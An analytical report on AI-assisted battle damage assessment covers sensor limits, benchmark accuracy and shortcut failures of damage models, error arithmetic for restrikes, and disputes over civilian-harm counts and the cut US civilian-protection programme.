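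The Navy wants to assess damage to ships from long range. Cameras on aircraft can do this from a safe distance only in clear air, and enemy air defences may keep the aircraft away altogether. Inknowvation's *Long Range Maritime Battle Damage Assessment* lists a research award of just over $1 million to Lambda Science for this problem.

NGA asked for an automated damage detector in April 2025. Its request, reproduced in HigherGov's *Capabilities for the Detection or Classification of Physical Damage using Remote Sensing*, required bidders to attach a confidence level that people could understand to each estimate, and to state where and under what conditions their software would work. If they used more than two grades of damage, the grades had to match the military's own. NGA assumed that people would review the output, and wanted the software to reduce their workload rather than replace them.

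Kitware won $999,998 for a damage assessment project that runs from September 2025 to September 2027. According to *Artificial Intelligence Multimodal Damage Assessment (AI-MDA)* (2025), developers cannot collect local examples in advance because a region has few damaged buildings before a war. Kitware therefore starts with a large model trained on general satellite images, which converts each picture into a list of numbers. A small damage detector then learns from those numbers with only a few labelled examples. The project focuses on commercial radar, and Kitware also plans to make the radar images resemble photographs. The converted images would be easier for an analyst to read, but they may contain plausible details that the radar never recorded.

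The Department of the Air Force is also looking for proposals under the topic *Commercial-Derived Insights for Novel Tactical Surveillance, Reconnaissance, and Tracking (TacSRT) Capabilities* (HigherGov, 2026), which includes change detection and automated analysis of commercial satellite data. At this stage companies only have to show that their ideas are feasible.

The two Kitware contracts and the Navy award total about $3.5 million over several years. The US defence budget for 2026 alone set aside $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy, according to an article reposted by SoylentNews. Classified programmes may be much larger, but the published contracts suggest that damage assessment has received little of the money.

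### Someone has to collect the images

Even perfect software cannot assess damage until an image arrives. Suppose a satellite passes over the missile store 12 hours after the strike, the image takes two hours to reach the analysts, and one of them needs an hour to study it. The assessment takes 15 hours, or 14 if software does the analyst's work in a second. The saving is much larger when hundreds of images are already queued, as they were in the Gulf War, because software can analyze them all within minutes.

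Cloud adds to the delay for optical satellites. If it hides the store on half of all passes, a usable picture takes two passes on average, and one time in eight the first three passes all fail. Radar satellites can see through cloud, but there are a limited number of them, and each can image only a limited area per orbit. A drone can watch for longer if it survives, but it cannot search for new targets while it is watching one that has already been struck. A high tempo increases the demand for both damage images and target searches.

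Software can make better use of the sensors. The detector NGA requested is meant for deciding where to collect more images and which cases analysts should study first. If a force has struck 1,000 buildings and a quick radar survey finds clear changes at 700, commanders could send drones first to the other 300, where the bombs may have missed or done all their damage inside.

NGA also plans a service that would continuously offer its staff options for directing satellites. It expects the volume of satellite data to nearly triple within five to ten years as new government and commercial satellites enter service. The added satellites would shorten some waits but would not guarantee a view of a particular store at a particular hour.

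People outside the armed forces depend on the satellite images that companies choose or are allowed to sell. During the 2026 war, the satellite company Planet Labs said the US government had asked it to limit images of the Middle East, according to Dagens' *Chinese AI helps Iran target US troops with deadly precision*. The aim was to keep the images from Iran, but such limits also leave independent analysts with fewer images for checking official damage claims.

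### Does the target still work?

Image methods measure only physical damage, but targeteers consider a target destroyed only if it can no longer do its job. In the Modern War Institute article, Jesse Crifasi proposes using AI in the assessment stage, including tools that group similar cases and show the reasoning behind their results. The published networks trained on xBD only grade buildings by their appearance.

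Rinaldo and colleagues show that an area's function can change considerably while its buildings stay the same. They combined their radar map of Gaza with satellite measurements of light at night, as a sign of economic activity. In damaged areas, the war cut the light by 68.5% on average. During the ceasefire of 24 to 30 November 2023, it rose by a quarter from its post-damage level. Little of Gaza could have been rebuilt in that week, and the researchers point to fuel deliveries for generators and people returning to their homes.

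Night-light measurements each cover an area about half a kilometre across, so they are useful for assessing damage to a district but not to a single missile store. Assessing a store requires other evidence, such as engine heat, trucks at the loading doors or radio communications. Software can gather these signs, but someone has to estimate how strongly each one indicates that the store is working.

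Suppose analysts start by giving the store a 50% chance of working. They have a 40% chance of intercepting a call about loading that night if it is working, and a 2% chance if it is not, to allow for a false message. A call raises the probability that the store is working to 95%. Hearing nothing lowers it only to 38%, because crews at a working store often keep quiet. The 40% and the 2% have to come from people who know how this enemy uses its radios.

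## How far can automated assessments be trusted?

Software assesses damage most accurately when its training data matches the new data in event, sensor and type of damage. Such training data is rarely available in a new war. Few published tests cover buildings hit by guided weapons, so most of the evidence comes from earthquakes, storms and fires.

### Familiar and unfamiliar disasters

The 2026 BRIGHT Challenge measured how much accuracy software loses in a new disaster. *Advancing All-Weather Building Damage Mapping to the Instance Level* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of 46 teams. Their software had to use a detailed photograph from before each disaster and a radar image from after it to outline every building and grade it as intact, damaged or destroyed. The score, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 1 and depends on whether the software finds each building,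 how closely it outlines it and whether it gives the right grade, so it is not the share of buildings graded correctly.

The best team's software scored 0.513 on unseen images of disasters it had trained on. The organisers then released images of two new disasters, a wildfire in California and a hurricane in Jamaica. The winner of that round scored 0.182, while the first-round leader scored 0.069, less than half as much. A buyer could not have used the first-round ranking to pick the best software for the new disasters.

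The scores also varied by grade of damage.

| Software and test | Intact | Damaged | Destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' basic model, familiar disasters | 0.307 | 0.103 | 0.142 |
| Organisers' basic model, new disasters | 0.055 | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| Second-placed team, its own validation test | 0.354 | 0.038 | 0.409 |
| Leading teams, new disasters | about 0.1 | 0.24 to 0.34 | varied widely |

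In the second-placed team's own test, "damaged" was by far the hardest grade to get right. The missile store in the earlier example, with a third of its roof down, would get that grade. But on the new disasters, the leading teams scored best on "damaged". Chen and colleagues explain that the scores partly reflect how common each grade is. In Jamaica 55% of the buildings were damaged but standing, while in California 65% were destroyed.

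The winning team's software first identified the type of disaster and then adjusted its thresholds, for example by accepting weaker evidence for "destroyed" after a wildfire. It also retrained on its own most confident results from the new images. These steps, along with combining several models, raised its score from 0.110 to 0.182. Wildfires usually destroy the houses they reach, but an air force has no equally safe assumption to start from, because the assessment is meant to find out what share of the targets the bombing destroyed.

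Two new disasters are a small sample, and the season and the sensor changed along with the place. The organisers also aligned the photographs and radar images for the teams. In practice, a misalignment of a few metres can cause a house in one image to be compared with its neighbour in the other.

Performance falls similarly on free satellite images with 10-metre pixels. Dietrich and colleagues scored their network's damage grading from 0 to 1, using a measure that counts both misses and false alarms. When the network had not trained on the disaster it was grading, its score fell from 0.96 to 0.83 for a wildfire in Santa Rosa, California, and from 0.62 to 0.39 for Hurricane Matthew. It scored zero on an earthquake in Mexico, even though it had trained on other images of the same earthquake. It failed because the damage affected single small buildings scattered across a dense city, and precision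 strikes can leave a similar pattern.

One way around the problem is to train a small new model for every disaster. *HASTE* (Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft platform on which an analyst labels some buildings in the new image and the software grades the rest. In one part of Jamaica after Hurricane Melissa in 2025, it found 96% of the damaged buildings, and 82% of its damage flags were correct. In another part, the figures were 86% and 71%. People reading the same images supplied the reference answers. When compared with field checks after a tornado in Mississippi, the software found 80% of the damaged buildings, and 86% of its flags were correct. An air force could train a model this way after the first day of a campaign if analysts had established what happened to enough of that day's targets.

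An outside test of two such models was less encouraging. *Implementation of remote-sensing models to identify post-disaster health facility damage* (Ramachandran, Yadav and Schroeder, 2025) compared Microsoft's and Google's damage maps of the 2023 earthquakes in Turkey for 25 hospitals and 13 dialysis centres. Each model found only 43% of the damaged facilities, which works out at three of seven, though both correctly identified over 90% of the undamaged ones. With so few damaged buildings, the true detection rate could be between 10% and 82%.

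Both models did better on the hospitals than on the dialysis centres. One model found all three damaged hospitals but none of the four damaged dialysis centres, and the other found two hospitals and one centre. The reference answers for the hospitals came from people reading satellite images, while those for the dialysis centres came from a Turkish medical institute's reports from the ground. Four centres are too few to show that the source of the answers explains the difference, but any test whose reference answers come from images will miss damage that images cannot show.

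Tests on war damage are narrower still. In Gaza, only about half of the buildings that Ballinger's radar test flagged had a matching UN mark. The Debrief's *new ai tool uses free satellite data to reveal warzone destruction* reports that the faster radar test by Racek and colleagues classified 2,437 of 10,964 buildings in one district of Mariupol as destroyed, but few confirmed cases were available to check this against. *Fusion of AlphaEarth Embeddings and Sentinel-1 Time-Series for Conflict-Related Urban Damage Mapping* (Ślesiński, Karwowska and Lewińska, 2026) warns that radar-only measures remain sensitive to grainy noise and the satellite's viewing angle.

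*Changes in Gaza* (2025) reports strong results on a new set of images with six categories of damage and construction, but results from one territory do not show how a model would perform on an airbase elsewhere. *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Satellite-Based Analysis of Battle-Damaged Agricultural Fields in Ukraine* (2026) has the same limitation, since all its real images come from one region and one satellite source. Its software gives a patch of farmland the same "bombed" label whether it contains one crater or 50, and cannot determine whether unexploded weapons remain.

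### Judging a building by its neighbours

A fire or an earthquake usually damages whole streets, so a model can score well by assessing the street instead of the building. In *Neighbourhood Shortcuts in Building Damage Assessment from Very-High-Resolution Satellite Imagery* (October 2026), Guo, Wan and colleagues tested nine models for this shortcut on xBD, the standard set of labelled disaster photographs.

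They first sorted the buildings by whether their grade matched that of other buildings within about 30 metres. Where at least three-quarters of the neighbours had the same grade, the models were right 94% to 96% of the time. But the models missed 32% to 50% of damaged buildings among mostly intact ones, and wrongly labelled as damaged 22% to 43% of intact buildings among mostly damaged ones. Buildings that differed from most of their neighbours made up only 3.6% of the test set, so these errors hardly affected the overall scores.

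Isolated damage might be harder to see. To test this, the researchers took images of damaged buildings in damaged surroundings, cut the buildings out, and pasted them, pixel for pixel, onto empty ground among intact buildings. They ran the test on seven of the models, which labelled only 11% to 23% of the moved buildings as damaged. When they moved intact buildings among heavily damaged ones, the models labelled 73% to 87% of them as damaged. The buildings had not changed, so the new surroundings must have caused the difference. Even when the researchers removed the building and left an empty plot among the ruins, the models gave 56% to 89% of the plots a damage grade.

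These figures exclude floods because xBD defines flood damage partly by the water around a building, so looking at the surroundings is correct in those cases.

The shortcut is only part of the problem. The researchers trained another model whose input was limited to each building and a narrow rim around it. It passed the relocation test, still labelling about 90% of the moved damaged buildings as damaged, but it missed 38% to 46% of the real isolated buildings that had been destroyed. Isolated damage is rare in the training images, and it may look different because there is less debris around it.

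The proposed remedy adds two networks to an existing model. One takes only the building and its rim as input. The other also takes in the surroundings, but the researchers trained it on images in which they had often swapped the surroundings for those of another building. For each grade, the software multiplies the probabilities from all three, then picks the grade with the highest product. Suppose the existing model gives a bombed house in an intact street a 0.8 probability of being intact and 0.2 of being damaged. If the other two give 0.1 and 0.3 for intact, and 0.9 and 0.7 for damaged, the products are 0.024 for intact and 0.126 for damaged, so the software grades the house as damaged.

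| Test | Existing models | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Real isolated damaged buildings found | 50–68% | 59–66% |
| Real isolated intact buildings graded intact | 57–78% | 68–80% |
| Damaged buildings moved among intact ones, still labelled damaged | 11–23% | 42–54% |
| Intact buildings moved among damaged ones, labelled damaged | 73–87% | 27–44% |
| Isolated damaged buildings found in radar images (five other models) | 8–12% | 7–11% |

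The remedy mainly prevents false alarms. With it, three of the nine models found slightly fewer isolated damaged buildings, and all nine still missed more than a third of such buildings. Isolated damage was still almost undetectable in radar images, which an air force would need when clouds cover the target.

Guo and colleagues also ran three of the models on İslahiye, a Turkish town that was not in their training data. There, 43% of the damaged or destroyed buildings stood among intact ones, compared with 10% in xBD. The models found 1%, 31% and 32% of the 72 destroyed buildings without the remedy, and between 32% and 42% with it.

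These models do worst on a single wrecked building in an intact street, which is what a precision strike is meant to produce. A model that judges a building by its surroundings would report the target as intact and prompt a needless second attack. If the bombs missed and wrecked the surrounding buildings, the same model might report the target as damaged, and the attacker might leave it working. Unlike relief workers, an air force knows exactly which building it aimed at. But the two of the nine models that also received the building's outline did hardly better than the rest. The study did not test war damage and recommends doing so, because isolated damage is normal in war.

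### The same model in two campaigns

Suppose a force strikes 1,000 targets and destroys 800. A model correctly labels 90% of the destroyed targets as destroyed, but also gives that label to 20% of the surviving targets. The table compares this campaign with one in which the strikes destroyed only 400 targets and the model had the same error rates.

| | 800 destroyed | 400 destroyed |
|---|---|---|
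| Reported as destroyed | 760 | 480 |
| Of these, still working | 40 (5%) | 120 (25%) |
| Reported as surviving | 240 | 520 |
| Of these, already destroyed | 80 (33%) | 40 (8%) |

The model is the same in both campaigns, but a "destroyed" report is wrong one time in 19 in the first and one time in four in the second, because the second has more surviving targets that the model can wrongly report as destroyed. How far a commander can trust a report therefore depends on how well the strikes went, which the commander is using the reports to find out. The total number of targets reported destroyed can also err in either direction, and is 40 too low in the first campaign and 80 too high in the second.

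If the staff know both error rates, they can correct the total. When *p* is the true share destroyed and *r* the reported share,

r = 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p), so p = (r − 0.2) ÷ 0.7.

The formula correctly gives p = 0.8 for a report of 760 and p = 0.4 for a report of 480. It does not show which of the "destroyed" targets still work. It also fails if the error rates came from tests unlike the campaign. Suppose the model recognises only 60% of the 800 destroyed buildings because most of them stand in intact streets. It then reports 520 as destroyed, which the formula corrects to about 457. The staff would believe that nearly half of their successful strikes had failed.

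### Decoys, staged damage and old records

An enemy can raise these error rates on purpose. Tests on natural disasters do not measure how well software resists deception, because nobody stages the damage. Troops could make a working storehouse look damaged by scattering rubble and scorching the ground around it. The relocation test suggests they might not have to touch the building itself, since most models labelled an intact building as damaged once it stood among ruins. Troops could also stretch a painted sheet over a hole in a wrecked roof so that the building looks intact and attracts another bomb. Armed forces have not published comparable tests of their own software, which may be harder to fool.

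Decoys cause errors even when the damage grade is right. If 100 of the 800 destroyed targets were inflatable launchers, a perfect damage model would still count 800, though the enemy would have lost only 700 real targets. Checking again with the same recognition model offers little protection, because the wreckage may resemble a launcher for the same reasons the intact decoy did.

Software cannot assess what lies behind a collapsed tunnel entrance any better than an analyst can, and a second assessment might not show whether the site is back in use. After a cyclone in Madagascar in 2026, Microsoft's software labelled many buildings as damaged in February and undamaged in March. Robinson and colleagues could not say how much of this change was due to repairs and how much to inconsistency between the two runs.

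Poor reference data causes other errors. Cioppa and colleagues point out that the pre-event image may be too old to show newer buildings, which the software then misses or mistakes for damage. Building outlines can also be wrong. In 13 of the 50 health facilities that Ramachandran and colleagues reviewed closely, the outline used with the Microsoft model merged several buildings into one, so they received a single damage grade.

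Models may even learn from human labels to judge a building's damage by its surroundings. According to Cioppa and colleagues, emergency mappers may mark a building as "possibly damaged" because there is debris or a damaged building nearby. This helps rescuers decide where to look, since a cracked house can have an intact roof, but it is poor evidence of whether a bomb hit its target.

The most serious reference error is a wrong target record that feeds both selection and assessment. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional account of an AI-assisted strike with notes on the real technology, warns that mislabelled data can make decision support systems unreliable. An assessment of the strike on the school in Minab could have repeated such an error. If software had graded the damage correctly but taken the building's function from the outdated target database, it would have recorded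 the successful destruction of a military target. If the missiles had missed, it would have recommended another strike.

### From assessment to the next strike

Suppose a force skips the commander's usual review to save time and restrikes every target reported as surviving. In the campaign that destroyed 800 targets, it would restrike 240. Of these, 160 still work and 80 are already destroyed, so a third of the weapons would be wasted.

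If the second round destroys 80% of the working targets it hits, it destroys 128 more and leaves 32 working. Another 40 working targets don't receive a second strike because the record lists them as destroyed. The force has now destroyed 928 of the 1,000 targets, but more than half of the 72 that still work are no longer listed as targets to strike.

The software then assesses the 240 places again. If its mistakes were random, it would recognise 90% of the 80 wrecks. But a model that missed them because their roofs were intact will probably miss many of them again, and could mark all 80 for a third strike. Repeated reports from one model on one kind of image are not independent evidence. A drone with a thermal camera, or an analyst who asks why two strikes in a row appear to have failed, could stop the repeat strikes.

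A site can also change between strikes, as rescuers search the ruins or lorries come to clear the rubble. In Airwars' story, software flags lorries at a disused community centre as unusual activity, and the military mistakes the centre for a weapons site. Similar software could flag a clean-up as a sign that a target is working again. The first collateral damage estimate would not cover the people who had arrived since the strike.

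Errors can also carry over into the next version of the model. The winning BRIGHT team retrained its model on the model's own confident predictions. Chen and colleagues caution that this can reinforce a model's mistakes, though the contest did not measure by how much. If a force did the same without outside checks, the 40 working targets that the software had wrongly classed as destroyed would become training examples of destroyed targets.

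### The case for automation

Without software, many strikes would get no assessment. Suppose analysts can examine 300 of the 1,000 targets in a day and always grade them correctly. If they choose at random in the campaign that destroyed 800, they will find about 60 of the 200 targets that survived. The other 140 or so will be among the 700 they did not examine.

If the model sorts the targets first, the analysts can examine all 240 that it reports as surviving and a random 60 of those it reports as destroyed. They find 160 survivors among the 240 and probably three more among the 60, and miss about 37. They also cancel needless strikes on the other 80 targets that the model wrongly reported as surviving. A fairly inaccurate model can therefore help a great deal if analysts concentrate on the targets it reports as surviving.

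The 60 randomly chosen targets also show whether the model's reports can be trusted. In the campaign that destroyed only 400 targets, the staff would find about 15 of the 60 still working instead of three, and would know within a day that something was wrong.

Automated assessment has the advantage of speed once an image exists. During the 2023 wildfire in Lahaina, Hawaii, an image became available for Microsoft's team to download at 9 a.m., and the team delivered a map of 1,700 damaged buildings by 1 p.m. But in one of the areas mapped after Hurricane Melissa, clouds hid 65,000 of the 110,000 buildings.

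Software also applies one standard to every target. Two US headquarters disagreed about the parked Afghan aircraft in 2001. A single program would have given both the same answer, though that answer could still have been wrong. Two different programs may disagree. The Microsoft and Google maps of Turkey agreed only weakly, scoring 0.32 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is full agreement. A program can also repeat the same error across hundreds of targets, so its errors do not cancel out as scattered human errors might.

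Software can also attach a probability to each report and a range to each total. Robinson and colleagues estimated that 31,000 larger buildings were damaged in the area with heavy cloud, with a range of 26,000 to 37,000. A range is more useful than a total alone if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the targets given an 80% chance of being destroyed were destroyed. Calibration can fail in a new campaign for the reason shown above. In the two invented campaigns, the correct probability for the same "destroyed" report would be 95% in one and 75% in the other.

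### Tests that would establish reliability

A convincing test would use targets that had been hit by real weapons and inspected inside and out. Firing ranges and postwar surveys could supply the cases. Inspectors should record both how each target looked and whether it still worked. The test should include single hits in intact surroundings, near misses, cloud, old reference pictures, and a team that tries to fool the software with decoys and staged damage. Artificial examples alone can mislead. Guo and colleagues retrained a model on images with one pasted-in damaged building. It found 88% of such buildings in a test of the same kind but did no better overall on real buildings that differed from their neighbours.

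Testers should report the two error rates separately, for each grade and for isolated buildings. If 20% of surviving targets were wrongly assessed as destroyed, testers would need about 250 targets that had survived a strike to estimate that rate to within five percentage points, whereas the Turkish study had seven damaged facilities.

The test sites should also be new to the software. Cioppa and colleagues recommend that no combination of place and disaster appear in both the training and the test images. For purchases, they favour secret test cases held by an independent body, because suppliers who report their own scores have an incentive to pick flattering ones. A developer who sees enough scores can still tune software to the secret cases. The BRIGHT organisers allowed 20 entries a day in the first round but only ten in total on the new disasters. Another option is to have developers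 hand over finished software before the test cases are revealed.

Cioppa and colleagues add that no such test can guarantee results on new data. A force would therefore have to keep checking a random share of the "destroyed" reports throughout a campaign, with a different sensor where possible, because the weather, the weapons and the enemy's tricks will change after the test.

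## Who counts civilian harm, and who answers for errors?

Suppose the guards at the missile store had let a family shelter in the guardroom on the night of the strike, and the blast killed four of them. Analysts would still grade the damage as moderate, because BDA covers only what happened to the target. A civilian harm assessment is a separate inquiry into whether a strike killed or injured civilians, and how many, and a force can complete BDA without starting one.

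Overhead images seldom show who died. In a satellite photograph with 50-centimetre pixels, a standing adult covers about one pixel, and a roof or rubble hides anyone underneath. Relatives may bury the dead before the next satellite passes, and some of the wounded die in hospital days later. Drone video shows people more clearly, but not whether a man in a yard was a soldier, a driver or a visitor. Investigators have to ask relatives, neighbours and hospital staff, then match their answers to the record of where and when the bombs fell. In enemy territory during a war, they usually have to do this remotely, using local news, death notices and social media.

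### Official and independent counts in Yemen

In spring 2025 the United States bombed the Houthis, the armed group that controls much of northern Yemen, for 52 days. Airwars, a British organisation that records civilian harm, counted at least 224 civilians killed in at least 30 incidents, out of more than 1,000 strikes. In its annual report to Congress, the Pentagon accepts 153 deaths in three incidents.

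The Pentagon's and Airwars' counts are close where both cover the same incident, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). The Pentagon accepts 80 deaths from a series of strikes on the port of Ras Isa, where Airwars found at least 84. It accepts five from a strike on a house in Sanaa, where Airwars initially found three or four. The third incident, at a detention centre, killed 68 people by the official count. Most of the gap of 71 deaths therefore comes from some 27 other incidents that the Pentagon did not accept. Airwars had referred the three accepted incidents to the US military.

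Different standards of proof explain part of such gaps. In an earlier case in Iraq, the US military acknowledged civilian deaths because it found them "more likely than not", according to *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*, an Independent article reposted by Newswav. Suppose ten reports each describe one death and each is 40% likely to be true. Under that standard, the official count is zero, although the best estimate is four. If each report were 60% likely to be true, the official count would be ten and the best estimate six.

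The two sides also have different evidence. The military knows where its bombs fell and may have video. Airwars has names, photographs and local testimony, but may not be able to establish whether a dead man was a fighter. The official total also depends on which operations it covers. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) notes that the Pentagon's total leaves out deaths from US strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific.

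### Somalia before and after Maven

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, November 2026) examined whether civilian harm changed when the US military began using AI. It used Airwars' records to compare alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and the two years after December 2017, when, according to Manson's book, Project Maven's image models arrived at Baledogle, an airbase where US special forces were stationed. The Intercept and Airwars jointly published the study as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's summary, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), except for the deaths per strike, which are calculated from those figures.

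| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect a higher rate. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but this is weak evidence that each strike became riskier. The ratios imply about nine such strikes out of 64 before Maven and at least 31 out of 153 afterwards. If the risk had stayed the same, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in four.

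Other things changed at about the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, a strike there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules, let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and used more private contractors. Shabibi lists these factors and writes that it is close to impossible to isolate AI's role, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. Comparing Somalia with a region that had the looser rules but not Maven might have helped.

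It is also uncertain how much the forces in Somalia used the software. Special forces there disconnected the early models, and if the models stayed disconnected for long, Maven cannot have contributed much to many of the 153 strikes.

Shabibi finds no evidence that introducing AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The data support that conclusion, but they could not have shown a modest improvement, because looser rules could have cancelled it out. Palantir replied that its technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The article included no response from the Pentagon.

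Official figures for Somalia are little help. In 2020 The War Horse, a news site about the US military, reported that US Africa Command had admitted to killing four civilians in more than 13 years of strikes. All four died in 2018 or 2019, within the period for which Airwars counted at least 79 civilian deaths. DeCamp (2026), in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*, reports for an anti-war news site that the command stopped publishing casualty estimates and civilian harm assessments in 2025. Repeating the study for 2026 would therefore mean relying on the independent count alone.

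### The US civilian harm programme

The Pentagon set out to improve its own inquiries in August 2022, after years of heavy civilian casualties in Iraq and Afghanistan. Its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan listed 133 actions under 11 objectives, due by the end of September 2025. The actions covered inquiries after strikes and work before them, such as mapping where civilians live and appointing "red teams" to challenge target identifications. Congress required a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence by law. In September 2024 the Joint Staff updated its targeting manual, *Joint Publication 3-60*, to include lessons about civilian harm.

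The programme had problems before it was cut. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that the department's components struggled to hire qualified people. The steering committee did not settle which offices were responsible for which actions until December 2024. Still, by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the programme's eleven objectives and partly completed the other four. A shared database of civilian harm was due to open that October.

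In early 2025 Hegseth asked the top commanders whether to cut the civilian-protection programme's staff by 65%, keep only a small office in Washington, or abolish the programme. Nine chose the 65% cut, the mildest option, and two rejected all three, according to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), a ProPublica report. Central Command warned that cuts would raise the risk of misidentifying targets and make US operations less efficient, but the Army's civilian leadership called the programme redundant. Current and former officials said Hegseth considered the focus on civilians "woke" and at odds with "maximum lethality".

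Hegseth cut far more than 65% of the civilian protection workforce, from just under 200 people to about two dozen, some of them part-time. The Center of Excellence went from 40 people to nine, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). Central Command kept one person from a team that Defense One puts at 16 and The Intercept at ten. The command had said it needed at least nine. The Army also stopped funding the database.

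The Inspector General reported in May 2026 that the Pentagon had not fully met any of the 11 objectives by the deadline, and warned that it "may not comply" with its own civilian harm policy, which federal law requires it to have and to follow. Just Security, a legal and policy journal, argues that the findings show the Pentagon is violating that law. The Joint Staff replied that the Pentagon continues to meet its legal requirements. The undersecretary for policy saw no need for the compliance plan that the Inspector General recommended, so the recommendation remains unresolved. A former head of harm assessments at the Center of Excellence told The Intercept (2026) that the report was a "whitewash" that played down the damage.

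The Pentagon may restore part of the programme. In April 2026 the same undersecretary, Elbridge Colby, proposed a staff of 70, and Defense One's sources say the commanders support it. However, Allam and Rose (2026) report in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* that the United States sent no delegation to a September meeting of allies at NATO headquarters on protecting civilians, part of an effort it had co-founded.

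### Assessments at the tempo of 2026

In May 2026, Admiral Cooper told Congress that 13,629 munitions had been used against Iran and that one civilian casualty investigation was active. He also said the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. Airwars had by then recorded hundreds of incidents in Iran.

Other campaigns give a rough estimate of how much work a fuller effort would take. In Yemen, Airwars recorded about three harmful incidents per 100 US strikes. At that rate, 13,000 targets in Iran would produce about 390 incidents, or ten a day at the campaign's average tempo. Somalia's rate of one incident per five strikes would produce 2,600, but many of the strikes in Somalia were aimed at people rather than sites.

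There is no published figure for how long an assessment takes. Suppose one person needs ten working days to collect the strike records, study the video, contact witnesses and write up the result. The 390 cases would then take one person almost 18 years, Central Command's former team of 16 just over a year, and a staff of 70 about 11 weeks if they did nothing else. Keeping up with ten new cases a day during the campaign would take about 100 assessors. If a two-hour check could confirm or dismiss most reports, a much smaller team could handle those, but the remaining cases are likely to be the hardest and deadliest.

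Software may shorten some of this. The Center of Excellence developed an AI assistant that cut the time to produce civilian assessments by 97% in an Army exercise. Those assessments described the civilian environment of an operation, such as who lives where, and did not investigate deaths. The same saving would reduce a ten-day inquiry to about two and a half hours, but software cannot make it faster to reach a witness in hiding or a hospital that has lost its telephone line.

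### Verifying hundreds of targets a day

Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. The United Kingdom has ratified the protocol. The United States has not, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones, so the law sets no minimum time for verifying a target.

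How much verification is feasible depends on how long the opportunity to strike will last. If a launcher crew is raising a missile, there may be time for only one clear video. If a building has been in a database for ten years, there is time to get a recent image and check who uses it now. The duty to verify applies to each attack separately, so approving 500 targets in a day does not lower the requirement for any of them.

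Lawyers and officers disagree about whether tempo itself counts as a circumstance that justifies less checking. Critics argue that a commander who chooses to strike 1,000 targets on the first day cannot then cite a shortage of time. Others argue that surprise and massed strikes protect the attacker's own troops and may shorten the war. Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula, who led air operations early in the war in Afghanistan, makes a related point in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*. He recalls that restrictive rules once made US forces pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, and he asks how many people died as a result. In 2015, planners told him that approving a target in Syria could take more than 45 days.

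Deptula's argument is strongest for targets that can move or fire. Most fixed buildings will still be there the next day. If 50 of 1,000 first-day targets lack recent evidence, postponing them still allows 95% of the strikes to go ahead. Some of the 50 may matter enough to justify the risk, but a commander can decide that for each one.

Deptula also doubts that tools for checking civilian presence would suit a war with China, where he expects thousands or tens of thousands of targets a day, many of them far from civilians. A Pentagon official told the magazine that relying on speed greatly increases the risk to civilians, and that Chinese jamming could send weapons off course.

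A commander may rely on software to verify targets if the reliance is reasonable. Commanders are judged on the information reasonably available to them at the time, and the law does not require them to examine every image in person. They already rely on informants, radar operators and staff, but they need some grounds for trusting each source. With software, a commander needs to know what it checks, how often it is wrong in similar conditions and whether it has issued a warning about this target. If the software's score leaves real doubt, US policy since 2023 has been to presume that the building is civilian.

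An officer who approves 500 targets in a 12-hour shift has about 86 seconds for each. That is too little time to verify much, so the officer is trusting the work of others. This can be reasonable if a named analyst has looked at current evidence for each target, but not if the analyst assumes that the software checked the date of the evidence and the officer assumes that the analyst did. Just Security argues that the United States falls short of its duty to take constant care and feasible precautions when it uses AI in targeting, partly because no clear standard exists for measuring compliance.

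### From data owner to state

When a wrong target gets through, several people and organisations will usually have contributed, and each can name another.

| Who | What they control | Whom they can blame |
|---|---|---|
| Data owner | Whether the target record is up to date | Analysts who saw a change and did not report it; leaders who cut staff |
| Analyst | Whether the evidence supports the target | The data owner; the software; superiors who set the pace |
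| Approving officer | Whether the target goes forward | The analyst who prepared the file; the lawyer who cleared it |
| Commander | Tempo, thresholds and which checks are mandatory | The approving officer; politicians who wanted faster results |
| Vendor | What the software checks and displays | The customer who supplied the data and chose the settings |
| State | Rules, staffing and purchases | An individual's mistake; a faulty product |

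After the Minab strike, Palantir pointed to the government's data. Settings can also shift responsibility, as with another Palantir product, the Collateral Concern Check, which searches the area around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and housing in the no-strike list and other data sets. Palantir's engineers told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the user chooses the radius, the additional data sets and how many checks to run. They also acknowledged that the no-strike list can be out of date. If a headquarters sets the radius at 100 metres and a school stands 120 metres away, the software works as designed and the officer sees no warning. Whoever chose the radius months earlier may have moved to another post.

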